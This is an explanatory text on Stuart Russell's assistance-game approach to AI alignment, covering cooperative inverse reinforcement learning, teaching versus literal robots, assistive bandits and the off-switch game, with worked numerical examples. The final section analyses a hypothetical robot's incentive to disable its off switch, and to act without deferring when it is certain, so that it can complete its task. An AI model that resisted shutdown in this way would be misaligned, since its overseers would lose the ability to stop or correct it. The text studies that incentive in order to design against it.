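The problem appears even when a robot is only choosing a drink for a visitor. The robot assigns a probability of 0.6 to the visitor wanting coffee and 0.4 to the visitor wanting tea. The right drink is worth 10 points and the wrong one −5. Serving coffee is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4 on average, and serving tea is worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 5 = 1. If the robot can't find out more, it should serve coffee. A second robot, whose designer wrote "coffee 4, tea 1" as its reward function, should do the same, so an observer couldn't tell the two apart.

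Now suppose that either robot can ask the visitor which drink they want. The interruption takes 1 point off its score, and the visitor answers truthfully. The uncertain robot asks, serves the right drink and scores 10 − 1 = 9. The robot with the fixed numbers doesn't ask, because hearing "tea, please" would leave its numbers at 4 and 1, so asking would only reduce its score from 4 to 3.

The proof breaks down at its second line. Once the robot can ask, its actions depend on the answer, and the answer depends on the true reward. So d now varies with R, and the expected value gains an extra term, the covariance between what the robot does and what the visitor wants:

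E[Σ d R] = Σ E[d] E[R] + Σ Cov(d, R).

A robot that served coffee to six in ten visitors at random, and tea to the rest, would average 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.8 points. A robot that asks serves the two drinks in the same proportions but gives them to the right people, which adds 7.2 points for a total of 10, before any points deducted for asking. The visitor can also produce the covariance: if the robot puts out both drinks, the visitor can choose the right one without the robot learning anything beforehand.

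Whether asking is worthwhile depends on how sure the robot already is.

| Probability that the visitor wants coffee | Serve coffee | Serve tea | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 | 2.5 | 9 |
| 60% | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| 90% | 8.5 | −3.5 | 9 |
| 95% | 9.25 | −4.25 | 9 |
| 100% | 10 | −5 | 9 |

The robot stops asking when it is more than about 93% sure. If the visitor sometimes names the wrong drink, asking is worthwhile for a robot that is 60% sure only if the answer is right more than two-thirds of the time.

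If the robot asks because it is uncertain, it has less reason to ask as it learns. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues end their paper by hoping for machines that "provably converge to the right purpose as they go along". A machine that had fully converged would have no more reason than a fixed-objective machine to consult Alice about her preferences, which is fine only if it had learned them correctly. Russell has tended to emphasise lasting uncertainty. In *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (Scientific American, June 2016), he wrote that the machine might never become completely certain, and in a 2022 interview for *AI and Uncertainty* he called the uncertainty permanent.

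### What the machine is uncertain about

The robot may also be uncertain about the world, such as whether there is any milk, which it can check by looking in the fridge. We could treat the visitor's taste as another fact about the world by adding "prefers coffee" or "prefers tea" to the hidden part of the state. The reward function would then be "10 points for the drink the visitor prefers, −5 for the other", which is fixed and known. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the same method to turn their game into a POMDP. A sceptic could fairly conclude that uncertainty about the objective is only uncertainty about one more fact about the world, and that the robot still has a fixed objective.

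This is mathematically correct, and the 2016 paper itself describes the robot's aim as a fixed objective. But the cup-carrying robot's designer fixed its points in advance, while here the points depend on a fact about a person. Unlike a fridge, a person can answer questions, volunteer a correction or give a misleading impression. Russell says the main difference between the old and new models is that in the new one, information about preferences flows from humans to machines while the machines are running. He treats the old model as an extreme case of the new one, suitable only when people can specify the relevant objectives completely and correctly.

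**Moral uncertainty** is doubt about what one ought to do, and it can remain even when everyone's preferences are known. For example, we might know that the visitor wants coffee but not whether to serve it, because their doctor has forbidden it. Or we might know that two visitors both want the last cup but not who should get it. Russell lists several such problems as unsolved, including how to weigh the interests of different people, how to compare the strength of their preferences, and what to do about the preferences of evil people.

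Russell's machine is also certain that it should serve human preferences, because its designer has already decided that. In Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, Russell replies to a critic that nobody he knows in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend, believes in a single universal set of human values to put into a machine. His proposal allows for people wanting different things. But a philosopher who thinks that some preferences deserve no weight, or that animals matter in their own right, would still disagree with the first principle. If the philosopher were right, the machine could not discover it from human choices alone.

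The visitor's preferences may also be incomplete. Someone who has never tasted coffee or tea may have no preference between them for the robot to discover. This is different from being indifferent. If a biscuit is added to the tea, an indifferent visitor who likes biscuits will choose the tea, whereas a visitor with no settled view of the two drinks may still be unable to choose. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions for a utility function include completeness, which requires a person to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. Every reward function in the robot's prior therefore ranks one drink above the other or rates them equally, and none of them describes this visitor. Asking the visitor might even create the preference that the robot was trying to find.

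Russell notes that researchers can extend the model to cover people who have preferences but don't know them. Changing preferences are harder to handle. He asks whether a machine should serve a person as they are in 2022, as they will be in 2035, or some average of the two. He also warns that a machine might gradually mould people's preferences into ones that are easier to satisfy, as he accuses social media algorithms of already doing.

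### Russell's statements from 2013 to 2019

In *Human Compatible*, Russell recalls first raising his concerns about AI in public in November 2013, in a talk to a mostly retired audience at the Dulwich Picture Gallery in south London. He listed five candidates for the biggest event in humanity's future, including an asteroid strike and a cure for ageing, and chose the arrival of superintelligent AI. His account of the talk includes a warning about AI but no proposal for building it differently.

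Russell traces the proposal to a journey on the Paris Metro in 2014, while he was on sabbatical. He told Quanta Magazine for its 2020 profile that he was on his way to a choir rehearsal, learning his part in Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei* through headphones. It struck him that what mattered, and therefore the purpose of AI, was "in some sense the aggregate quality of human experience".

Accounts of the journey differ slightly on its date. *AI and Uncertainty* places it on a winter evening in 2014. De Quetteville writes "nearly 10 years ago" in an undated article that refers to General Sir Nick Carter as head of the British armed forces, a post Carter left in November 2021. Taken literally, that would put the journey in about 2012 or earlier. The phrase is probably loose, since Russell mentions in *Human Compatible* that he was living in Paris in April 2014. Early 2014 also fits better than December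 2014, because the next step in the story came a few months later and the main ideas were on Russell's slides by the first week of January 2015.

The retellings also differ about how much occurred to him on the train. In the Quanta Magazine version, he thought of the purpose of AI and wondered how machines would know what the quality of human experience was. He told de Quetteville that he saw AI's ignorance of this as an interesting new way of thinking about the subject, and "tucked it away". In 2022, he told the interviewer for *AI and Uncertainty* that a key part of the epiphany was realising that the uncertainty is permanent. This latest version includes more of the finished theory than the others, which is a reason not to rely on it for what he thought in 2014.

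The Metro idea also differed philosophically from the book's principles, because it was about experience rather than preferences. Someone may want a promise kept after her death, for example, although she will never experience the result.

A few months after the Metro journey, at a meeting on AI governance at the German foreign ministry, Russell discussed IRL with Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*. "That was where the two things came together," he told Quanta Magazine. Machines that didn't know what humans prefer could use some kind of IRL to learn more. On this account, thinking about the purpose of AI led Russell to want an uncertain machine, and the IRL problem from 1998 gave him a way for it to learn.

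What Russell wrote at the time is better evidence than his recollections. In November 2014, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier argued in *The Myth Of AI*, published on the website Edge, that fears of AI taking over the world were a kind of religious mythology. In the discussion that followed, Russell gave two reasons for concern. A machine's utility function might not match human values, and a capable machine would try to preserve itself and acquire resources in order to succeed. He added that an optimiser often pushes anything left out of its objective to an extreme. He proposed building intelligence that is "provably aligned with human values". He mentioned neither IRL nor a machine uncertain about its objective, but the omission proves little because Edge had asked for no more than 500 words.

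Both appear in Russell's slides for a talk, *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*. The programme in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) dates the talk to 3 January 2015. Russell proposed IRL, then what he called "Cooperative IRL", with a broad prior over what humans want and a risk-averse machine that would explore cautiously. His undated essay for Edge is so similar to these slides that it probably comes from about the same time. In it, he proposed that a machine should have a long conversation with us, and read our literature and history, before taking any serious action. He also anticipated the coffee objection, writing that a robot that watches its owner in the morning "is not learning to desire coffee or tea", but is learning its part in a decision problem it shares with people.

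Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot in the 2016 game maximises expected reward, with no aversion to risk. Suppose the robot can also serve water, which is worth 3 points to the visitor whatever they prefer. A robot that maximises expected reward still serves coffee, for an average of 4 points. One that counts losses double values coffee at 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points, so it serves water instead. This second robot is cautious even when it has no chance to ask, so the mean-reward argument doesn't apply to it. In the 2016 game, any caution has to come from what the robot might learn or from what the human might do.

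Russell made less of uncertainty in an interview that April, Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*, where he treated the machine's ignorance as a shortcoming that we might be able to tolerate. He presented IRL as one way a machine could get an approximation of human values, and gave the example of a robot watching someone grind "some brown round things" and then look happy. He said some human values might always remain mysterious, but the machine should not be very harmful if it got the basics right. He expected that "we will have to build in these value functions", and did not yet know whether more intelligent machines would need increasingly accurate ones.

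By June 2016, Russell saw uncertainty about the objective as part of the solution. In his article for Scientific American, he set out all three principles and called the machine's initial uncertainty "crucial". The mathematician Norbert Wiener had warned in 1960 that we had better be sure the purpose we put into a machine is the one we really want, and Russell thought the uncertainty partly avoided this problem. He wrote that the third principle, learning from human choices, borrows from IRL, but he didn't say this about the other two.

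Russell's wording changed slightly before the book. In the magazine, the machine was to serve human "values", which became "preferences" in 2019. In an undated set of slides, *AI: The Story So Far*, he called human behaviour the "best" source of information about values, while in the book he called it the "ultimate" source. The larger change was in how much he asked of his colleagues. In *Human Compatible*, he wrote that dropping the assumption of a definite objective would mean tearing out part of the foundations of AI and rebuilding many of the methods that rest on them.

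## Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

Alice makes coffee efficiently, so a robot that watches her every morning misses much of what it needs to know. It doesn't see where she keeps the spare coffee, because the jar is full. It also doesn't learn what to do when someone leaves the pot on the hot plate too long, because she never does.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' first objection to relying on IRL was that the robot might learn to want coffee for itself. Their second, which they thought harder to fix, was that IRL assumes people do a task as well as they can, as if nobody were watching. But if Alice wants the robot to learn, she will open the cupboard and explain the steps. The robot might ask what the button with the steam symbol does, or make a first, undrinkable cup under her guidance. Standard IRL doesn't allow for this, because the person has no reason to teach and the robot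 can only watch. In their alternative, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the human and the robot are two players in a game, and the human's reward is the score for both.

### One round of the game

The 2016 paper defines the game as a tuple, much like an MDP, and illustrates it with the example of a human and a robot making office supplies.

| Element | Meaning | In the office |
|---|---|---|
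| S | States of the world, which both players see | The human's stock of paperclips and staples, and the round number |
| A^H | The human's actions | Make two paperclips, two staples or one of each |
| A^R | The robot's actions | Make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each |
| T | The probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions | New items always join the stock |
| Θ | The possible values of θ, which determines the human's reward | Any number from 0 (only staples matter) to 1 (only paperclips matter) |
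| R | The reward, given the state, both actions and θ | θ for each paperclip and 1 − θ for each staple |
| P₀ | The prior over the starting state and θ, which both players know | No stock, and every θ equally likely |
| γ | The discount factor | 1, so later items count in full |

The game starts with a random draw of θ from the prior. Suppose it is 0.8. The human sees this number and the robot doesn't. Both look at the state, each chooses an action, and each sees what the other did. The world moves to its next state, and both players receive the same reward, calculated with θ = 0.8. The next round begins from the new state with the same θ. (In the office version they take turns, with the human going first.)

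The robot "receives" the reward only in the sense that its designer wants the total to be high. Its policy can depend on past states and actions but not on past rewards, so it can't work out θ from them.

The human teaches and the robot learns when a better-informed robot would increase the reward they share. That reward has no separate term for teaching or learning. Economists study a similar relationship between an employer and an employee, but the employee has desires of their own. In CIRL, conflict arises only because the robot doesn't know θ.

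A 2014 paper by Fern, Natarajan and colleagues modeled a helper that is unsure of someone's goal before Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did. It treated the person as part of the environment, so the person in that model can reveal a goal but has no reason to teach it.

Researchers now usually speak of assistance games. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) treats CIRL as the earlier name for these games, but Dylan Hadfield-Menell, first author on the 2016 paper, told the podcast AXRP that CIRL is the simplest case. It has one human, one robot and one hidden number or list of numbers that never changes. Other assistance games might have several people, preferences that change, or a human who can't see the whole state of the world.

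### What the robot has to remember

Planning for two players who know different things is usually much harder than planning for one. Each player's best action depends on what the other has seen and how the other will interpret the actions so far. The general version of this problem is a decentralised POMDP, and general algorithms for it take doubly exponential time.

CIRL is easier because θ is the only thing that one player knows and the other doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to turn the game into a POMDP with a single decision-maker, a coordinator who sees the states and actions but not θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule that covers every possible θ, such as "make two staples if θ is below 0.5, and otherwise two paperclips". The human applies the rule to her θ, and the coordinator sees her action and updates its belief about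 θ.

The hidden state in this POMDP is the pair (s, θ), so the number of hidden states is the number of world states times the number of possible rewards. The paper's first theorem is that any pair of policies in the game has a matching policy for the coordinator that earns the same total reward. An agent in a POMDP needs to remember only its belief, as we saw with the four squares. So the best pair of policies can depend only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ. The human can work out this belief too, because she knows the prior and has seen everything the robot has.

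If the human and the robot each choose from three actions every round, there are 9^10, or about 3.5 billion, possible sequences of actions over ten rounds. If θ has only two possible values, the robot can replace whichever sequence occurred with a single number, the probability that θ has the first value.

The coordinator's problem is still large. At every step, the coordinator must choose a rule that gives the human an action for each possible value of θ. With three actions and ten values, there are 3^10, or 59,049, such rules. Later researchers found faster methods, but the reduction mainly helped show what the best solutions look like.

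To update its belief about θ, the robot also needs the human's whole policy, because Bayes' rule uses the probability of her action for each θ. If she makes one paperclip and one staple, what the robot should conclude depends on what she would have made under other values of θ.

### Paperclips and staples

It depends on whether the human is teaching. The office example is an **apprenticeship** game, in which the human demonstrates first and the robot then works alone. She makes two items, the robot makes either 50 of each kind or 90 of one kind, and the game ends.

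Suppose first that she ignores the robot and makes whatever is worth most to her, as IRL assumes an expert does. She makes two staples if θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips if it is above. She makes one of each only if θ is exactly 0.5.

The robot will get no more evidence after her turn, so it should act on the mean of its belief about θ. If she makes two paperclips, θ is between 0.5 and 1, with a mean of 0.75. Making 90 paperclips is worth 67.5 on average and making 50 of each is worth 50, so the robot makes paperclips. By the same reasoning, it makes 90 staples after she makes two staples. If she makes one of each, it concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each.

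A human who knows that the robot will respond like this is really choosing between three totals.

| She makes | The robot makes | Value of the total | If θ = 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 90 staples | 92(1 − θ) | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 50 of each | 51 | 51 |
| 2 paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92θ | 45.08 |

She should make two paperclips if 92θ is more than 51, so when θ is above 51/92 (about 0.554). She should make two staples if 92(1 − θ) is more than 51, so when θ is below 41/92 (about 0.446). For any θ in between, she should make one of each. At θ = 0.49, making one of each instead of two staples means her own two items are worth 0.02 less to her, but the robot's output is worth 4.10 more.

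The robot doesn't need to change its responses to suit her new policy, because although one of each now implies that θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 rather than exactly 0.5, the mean is still 0.5. Each player is therefore doing the best they can given what the other does, so their policies form an equilibrium.

This proves the paper's third theorem, that expert behaviour is not always the best response to a robot that expects an expert. If the human understands that the robot runs IRL, she has a reason to break its assumption that she behaves as an expert. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warned designers to expect this from experienced users.

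The example proves the point but doesn't show that it matters much. Without teaching, the expert and the robot together produce an average of 69 points over all values of θ. Teaching adds 25/92, or about 0.27. The gain is small because θ is usually outside the middle interval, and there the expert does the same thing whether or not she is teaching. Even a robot that could read θ directly would raise the average only to 69.28, so the robot could already infer nearly everything useful from the expert's choice.

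Too much teaching can also be worse than none. If she makes one of each whenever θ is between one-third and two-thirds, the payoff at θ = 0.4 is 51 instead of 55.2, and the overall average falls to 68.1.

### Teaching a robot to navigate

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then tried a task in which an expert's demonstration leaves out much more. A robot moves around a grid whose squares have different rewards. In the first half, a simulated human steers the robot, starting from the centre, while it learns. The robot then starts again from a random square and moves on its own.

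As in Ng and Russell's second algorithm, the reward of a square is a weighted sum of features. Each feature measures how close the square is to a particular point on the map, and its weight can be positive or negative. The robot knows where the points are and infers the weights by maximum-entropy IRL.

In the paper's example, an expert goes straight to the best square and stays there, which teaches the robot little beyond where the highest reward is. An instructive demonstration visits both high-reward areas, and the robot infers a reward map much closer to the true one.

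To find such a demonstration, the algorithm chooses the path τ that maximises

φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖².

Here φ(τ) is the total of each feature along the path, so the first term is the reward the human collects while demonstrating. φ_θ is the set of average totals the robot would expect from someone with her θ. The second term penalises paths that would mislead the robot about θ, and η sets the weight of this penalty relative to the reward.

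The experiment used 500 randomly chosen sets of weights in each condition, with either three or ten features, and tested both kinds of demonstration on the same weights. The main measure was regret, the reward that the robot loses by acting on its inferred weights instead of the true ones. The second, KL divergence, compared the paths that the two sets of weights would make likely, and the third was the distance between the inferred and true rewards. Lower is better on all three. The paper showed the results as a chart, and Hadfield-Menell gave the numbers in his doctoral dissertation, *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

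| Measure | 3 features, expert | 3 features, instructive | 10 features, expert | 10 features, instructive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | 11.3 | 0.2 | 16.1 | 4.3 |
| KL divergence | 5.53 | 0.1 | 6.2 | 2.4 |
| Distance from true reward | 9.7 | 1.0 | 15.3 | 13.3 |

All the differences were statistically significant. With three features, teaching reduced regret by about 98%. With ten, it reduced regret by 73% but reduced the distance from the true reward by only 13%. The robot had learned most of what it needed to act but was still quite wrong about the reward, rather like the learner in Ng and Russell's continuous grid.

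A follow-up experiment varied how well the robot expected the human to perform. Regret was lowest when the robot expected the human to make some mistakes. A robot that expects random movement learns nothing from a demonstration, and one that expects perfection can't distinguish between the many reward functions that have the same best path.

No people took part in either experiment. The simulated human knew exactly how the robot would interpret each path, which is a strong assumption to make about a real person.

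### When the robot expects a lesson

People change their behaviour when they teach. Ho, Littman and colleagues showed this in 2016 with 60 people recruited online, who moved through grids to reach a goal worth 10 points. Each of the three tile colours was either safe or deducted 2 points. Some participants played only for points, while others knew that a learner would watch their path and that the learner's points would add to their bonus. The teachers were more likely to visit several safe colours and to loop over safe tiles more than once.

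Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked what happens if a robot wrongly assumes that a person is teaching it. Suppose a robot wants to know whether it may walk on the grass, and initially considers either answer equally likely. If walking on the grass is allowed, a person who is just going somewhere takes the grass or the pavement with equal probability, while a teacher always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. The robot sees someone take the pavement. If it interprets this literally, it concludes that the grass is forbidden with probability 2/3, but if it assumes the person is teaching, it becomes certain that the grass is forbidden.

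Milli and Dragan call a robot literal if it assumes that people just do the task, and pedagogic if it assumes that they teach. They proved that, in any game where both players share a payoff U,

U(teacher, pedagogic robot) ≥ U(teacher, literal robot) ≥ U(non-teacher, literal robot) ≥ U(non-teacher, pedagogic robot).

The first and last inequalities hold because each robot gives the best response to the person it expects. The middle one holds because a teacher, by definition, does at least as well with a literal robot as a non-teacher does. So mistaking a non-teacher for a teacher is never better than the opposite mistake, and is usually worse.

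On the recorded paths, the pedagogic robot did worse than the theorem suggests. As expected, it was less accurate than the literal robot with people who weren't trying to teach. It was also slightly less accurate with people who were, though that difference was not statistically significant. One reason is that people who try to teach don't all do it the way the model predicts. The teaching model fit only 70% of the teachers better than the literal model did. In simulations, this mix of teachers reduced the pedagogic robot's accuracy to about 90%, too small a drop to explain the whole result.

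Milli and Dragan found a model of people that predicted the teachers' movements far better, but it did not help the robot infer their rewards more accurately. They also proved that a model can predict behaviour better yet be worse for inferring the reward behind it.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac defend the pedagogic robot, which they call pragmatic, because a literal one may leave people with no way to correct it. In their example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. In one possible shape, both new blocks go at the side. In the other, one goes on top and one at the side, and it doesn't matter who places which.

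Someone who wants the squat shape has to put her block at the side. Someone who wants the tall one, and isn't teaching, is equally likely to put hers at the side or on top. A literal robot that gives the squat shape a prior probability of b updates it to 2b/(1 + b) after seeing a block at the side. For b = 0.2 this is only 0.33, so the robot puts its block on top and builds the tall shape. If she puts her block on top, the robot puts the last one at the side, which also makes the tall shape. She therefore can't get the squat shape, even by acting more rationally.

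A pragmatic robot infers that a block at the side means the squat shape, because someone who wanted the tall shape would have put her block on top to avoid confusion. Teaching the robot this way loses no points, because people who want the tall shape can score just as well by starting on top. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac proved that, in games where people can signal each goal with a different action without losing points, one round of such reasoning gives the best possible pair of policies. A computer can find that pair quickly.

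They suggest that the robot's greater responsiveness is an advantage even if its model of the human is inaccurate. The block example doesn't fully support this. Suppose one person in five wants the squat shape and the robot knows it. These are the shares of people who get the shape they want:

| | People who teach | People who just build |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic robot | 100% | 60% |
| Literal robot | 80% | 80% |

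The pragmatic robot does better on average only if more than half of people teach. When people don't teach, it gives the squat shape to half of those who wanted the tall one. The literal robot makes fewer mistakes in that case, but they all affect the same minority, who can't avoid them.

### A human still learning what she likes

CIRL assumes that the human sees θ before the game starts and that θ never changes. Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that whether the first assumption is reasonable depends on what θ stands for. If θ describes what would really be good for the human, it may well stay the same, but she probably doesn't know it. If it describes how she feels today, she knows it better, but it will change.

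*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) relaxed the assumption that the human knows her own preferences. A multi-armed bandit is a row of slot machines with unknown average payouts, and the player has to find the best one by trying them. In the assistive version, the human asks for a machine, the robot decides which one to play, and only the human sees the payout. The robot has to learn what she likes from her requests while she is still learning it herself.

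Helping someone who already knows her preferences is easy in this model. The robot can play whichever machine she has asked for most often, and it will make only a limited number of mistakes on average, however long the game lasts. The same strategy can fail permanently with someone who is still learning. Suppose Alice knows that she quite likes tea, and her first coffee happens to be bad. She asks for tea from then on, so the robot keeps serving it, and she never finds out that she would usually have preferred coffee.

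A better robot would sometimes serve coffee anyway, less and less often but without ever stopping. Chan and colleagues proved that with such a robot, the share of drinks that are not Alice's favourite falls to zero in the long run, as long as she most often asks for the drink that has been best on average so far. The robot helps by giving her experiences she wouldn't have chosen. A robot in CIRL has no reason to do this, because in CIRL Alice already knows what she likes.

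They also found that a worse learner can be easier to help. Suppose every drink is either good or bad, and Alice repeats her request after a good one and switches at random after a bad one. On her own she never settles on a favourite. But the robot can infer from each request whether the last drink was good, so it has the same information as Alice and can use it as well as any algorithm could. In a 50-round simulation with four machines, this pair had a regret of 3.5, compared with 3.2 for the best learner on its own.

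The simulations also measured how much reward is lost by assuming that the human already knows her preferences. The figures are changes in reward compared with no help.

| How the simulated human learns | Robot has the right model | Robot assumes she already knows |
|---|---|---|
| Usually takes the best so far, sometimes a random one | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeats after a success, switches after a failure | +3.75 | −1.97 |
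| Takes each option as often as she thinks it likely to be best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours options that might turn out very good | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Plans almost perfectly | −0.71 | −1.50 |

In four of the five cases, the human did worse with a robot that made the wrong assumption than with no robot. The near-perfect planner did slightly worse even with a robot that had the right model, because she had little room to improve and the robot's own training was imperfect. These humans are all short algorithms, and Chan and colleagues say results for real people may differ. The model also doesn't cover preferences that drinking creates, because θ is still a fixed fact that Alice discovers by drinking.

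### Agreeing on a code

With the coordinator theorem, one can find the best pair of policies if the human and the robot can agree on a plan before she sees θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues said this does not solve the game in practice, since nobody can program the human. They left the problem of reaching such a plan to later work.

The human and the robot also have to share a prior. In the block example, if the human thinks the robot considers both shapes equally likely, she will expect it to respond to a block at the side with another at the side. If its prior for the squat shape is really 0.2, it will put its block on top. A real robot's prior comes from its designers or its data, and its owner has probably never seen that prior. Hadfield-Menell described choosing the prior as a gap in much of the analysis of assistance games.

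Even with a shared prior, there may be many plans that work. For instance, the human and robot could use a code that swaps paperclips and staples. A human who only wants paperclips would then make two staples, and a robot that knew the code would make 90 paperclips. A robot that didn't know the code would make 90 staples, which are worth nothing to her. In a longer game, she could use her moves as a binary code to describe her reward in as much detail as she liked. Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that this turns the original problem into a "preference specification specification problem", because the two now have to agree on the code. If they get it wrong, there is no limit to how badly the robot may do. Ordinary demonstrations carry less information, but they rely only on people roughly doing what they want.

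*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), which Russell co-wrote, gives the first efficient algorithms with a guarantee for learning a plan by playing. In this version, the players repeat a short game many times. The human's preference may differ from round to round, and the assistant sees the reward after each round. The human works out the plan a central planner would give both players and plays her part. This plan rarely changes, so the assistant has time to find the matching part by trial and error.

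In the long run, the pair earns at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed plan would have earned. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which would mean fast randomised algorithms exist for a huge class of problems believed to be hard. Making the average shortfall below that 63% ten times smaller takes roughly 10,000 times as many rounds if the players have agreed on nothing in advance, but about 100 times as many if they start with a shared way of translating the human's past actions into the assistant's policy. These guarantees apply to a human who runs the algorithm, so they don't show how quickly Alice and her robot would come to understand each other.

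Hadfield-Menell presents the game as a tool for analysis rather than a design for a safe machine. In the Future of Life Institute's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Inferring Human Preferences with Dylan Hadfield-Menell* (2018), he said that he and Russell saw wrongly specified objectives as partly "a bug in the theory" and had wanted to describe a system that would at least do the right thing in theory. He later told AXRP that analysis is the main use of assistance games, and that building today's systems as solutions to such a game would not do much to reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe, because current methods can't track the kinds of uncertainty that a very capable machine would need to.

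Russell thinks the best pair of policies for the human and the robot is mainly useful for finding the limits of communication. If the robot would still not know something important after both had done as well as possible, better teaching won't solve the problem. The robot needs more contact with the human, or more information from another source, before anyone lets it act alone.

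## The off-switch game

Suppose Alice's robot is certain that a cup of coffee is worth 10 points to her. As it sets off to fetch one, it estimates a 5% chance that she will switch it off on the way, in which case she gets no coffee. If it leaves its off switch alone, the trip is worth 9.5 points on average. If it disables the switch first, the trip is worth 10. As Russell put it in his 2016 article for Scientific American, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. The robot therefore has a reason to disable the switch even without a survival instinct.

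In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing imagined people keeping machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Later writers disagreed about how hard that would be. Some argued that a machine would have no reason to resist unless somebody programmed it to preserve itself, while Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that survival is useful for almost any goal. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell, replaced these informal arguments with a small model, a CIRL game reduced to a single decision.

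### Act, switch off or wait

Suppose the robot has a plan to reorganise Alice's kitchen. The plan would be worth U to her, and U may be negative. She knows U but can't write her preferences down for the robot, which has only a probability distribution over U. The robot has three possible moves. It can act without giving her a say, for example by disabling the switch. It can switch itself off. Or it can tell her the plan and wait for her to decide.

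| Robot's move | If Alice would allow the plan | If Alice would switch the robot off |
|---|---|---|
| Act | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Wait | U | 0 |

Let π(U) be the probability that Alice lets the robot go ahead when the plan is worth U. Waiting is then worth E[πU] on average. Without her, the robot can get E[U] by acting or 0 by switching itself off, and it would choose the larger. Its incentive to wait is the difference:

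Δ = E[πU] − max(E[U], 0).

If Alice is rational, she allows the plan when U is at least 0 and stops it otherwise, so πU is the larger of U and 0. The average of πU is therefore at least as large as both the average of U and 0, so Δ is never negative. It is positive whenever the robot thinks the plan might be either good or bad for Alice.

Suppose, for example, that U is equally likely to fall anywhere between −40 and 60. Acting is worth 10 on average and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, there is a 60% chance that Alice approves, and the plans she approves are worth 30 on average, so waiting is worth 18. Δ is therefore 8, which is the expected harm she prevents (a 40% chance of a bad plan times an average loss of 20).

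The proof doesn't depend on how confident the robot is, but the size of the incentive does.

| Range of U | Chance that the plan is bad | Act | Wait | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 40% | 10 | 18 | 8 |
| −10 to 90 | 10% | 40 | 40.5 | 0.5 |
| −1 to 99 | 1% | 49 | 49.005 | 0.005 |
| 0 to 100 | 0% | 50 | 50 | 0 |

An incentive of 0.005 points is positive but a weak safeguard. If asking Alice took even a hundredth of a point off the score, the robot in the third row would go ahead without her. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, added a penalty of this kind and proved that a robot with no uncertainty then never defers, even to a perfectly rational human. They advise people who value the off switch not to penalise the robot for communicating. A penalty for disabling the switch would help Alice, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues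 mention it as one possible extension of their model.

The result is closely related to a standard theorem about the value of information, which is that free information never lowers a decision-maker's expected utility, because they can always ignore it. If the robot could find out U before choosing, it would act 60% of the time, switch itself off the rest of the time, and average 18 points, the same as it gets by waiting. Alice has the information and uses it for the robot's purpose, so the robot gains as much as if she had told it U. She only has to reveal whether the plan's value is positive or negative, not whether it is 5 points or 50.

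The game doesn't specify why the robot is unsure of U. It may not know whether Alice likes tidy cupboards, or it may not know that a builder is coming tomorrow to rip them out. Her decision whether to switch the robot off handles either case. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that even a robot that knew her preferences exactly could need an off switch, because she might know a crucial fact that it didn't. The theorem requires the robot to be uncertain about the plan's value in a way that the human can resolve. The paper emphasises one such uncertainty, about the human's preferences.

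### A switch that works at random

The argument depends on Alice deciding according to U. Suppose a faulty wire makes the decision instead, letting the robot go ahead 60% of the time regardless of whether the plan is good. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 points, less than the 10 points from acting. Whatever the probability, waiting is worth between 0 and E[U], so it can't beat the better of switching off and acting. At best, it ties with the better option, a result Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare with earlier proposals for making a machine indifferent to its off switch.

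Alice also approves 60% of the time, yet waiting for her is worth 18. The difference of 12 points is a covariance, like the one that made it worthwhile to ask a visitor about drinks:

E[πU] = E[π] E[U] + Cov(π, U)

= 0.6 × 10 + 12.

Subtracting the 10 points for acting gives another way to write the robot's incentive when its best guess is to act:

Δ = Cov(π, U) − E[U] (1 − E[π])

= 12 − 10 × 0.4 = 8.

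The 4 points on the right are what the robot would lose if interruptions came at random, and the 12 points are what it gains because they don't come at random.

The robot could also learn from an interruption. If a rational Alice switched it off, updating its belief would lower its estimate of U from 10 to −20, and by that estimate she was right to stop the plan. An interruption from the faulty wire would leave the estimate at 10, which would still favor going ahead.

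A robot that is certain of U can't learn anything from Alice's decision. Write u for the value it is certain of. Its incentive is

Δ = −u(1 − π) if u is positive, and

Δ = uπ if u is negative.

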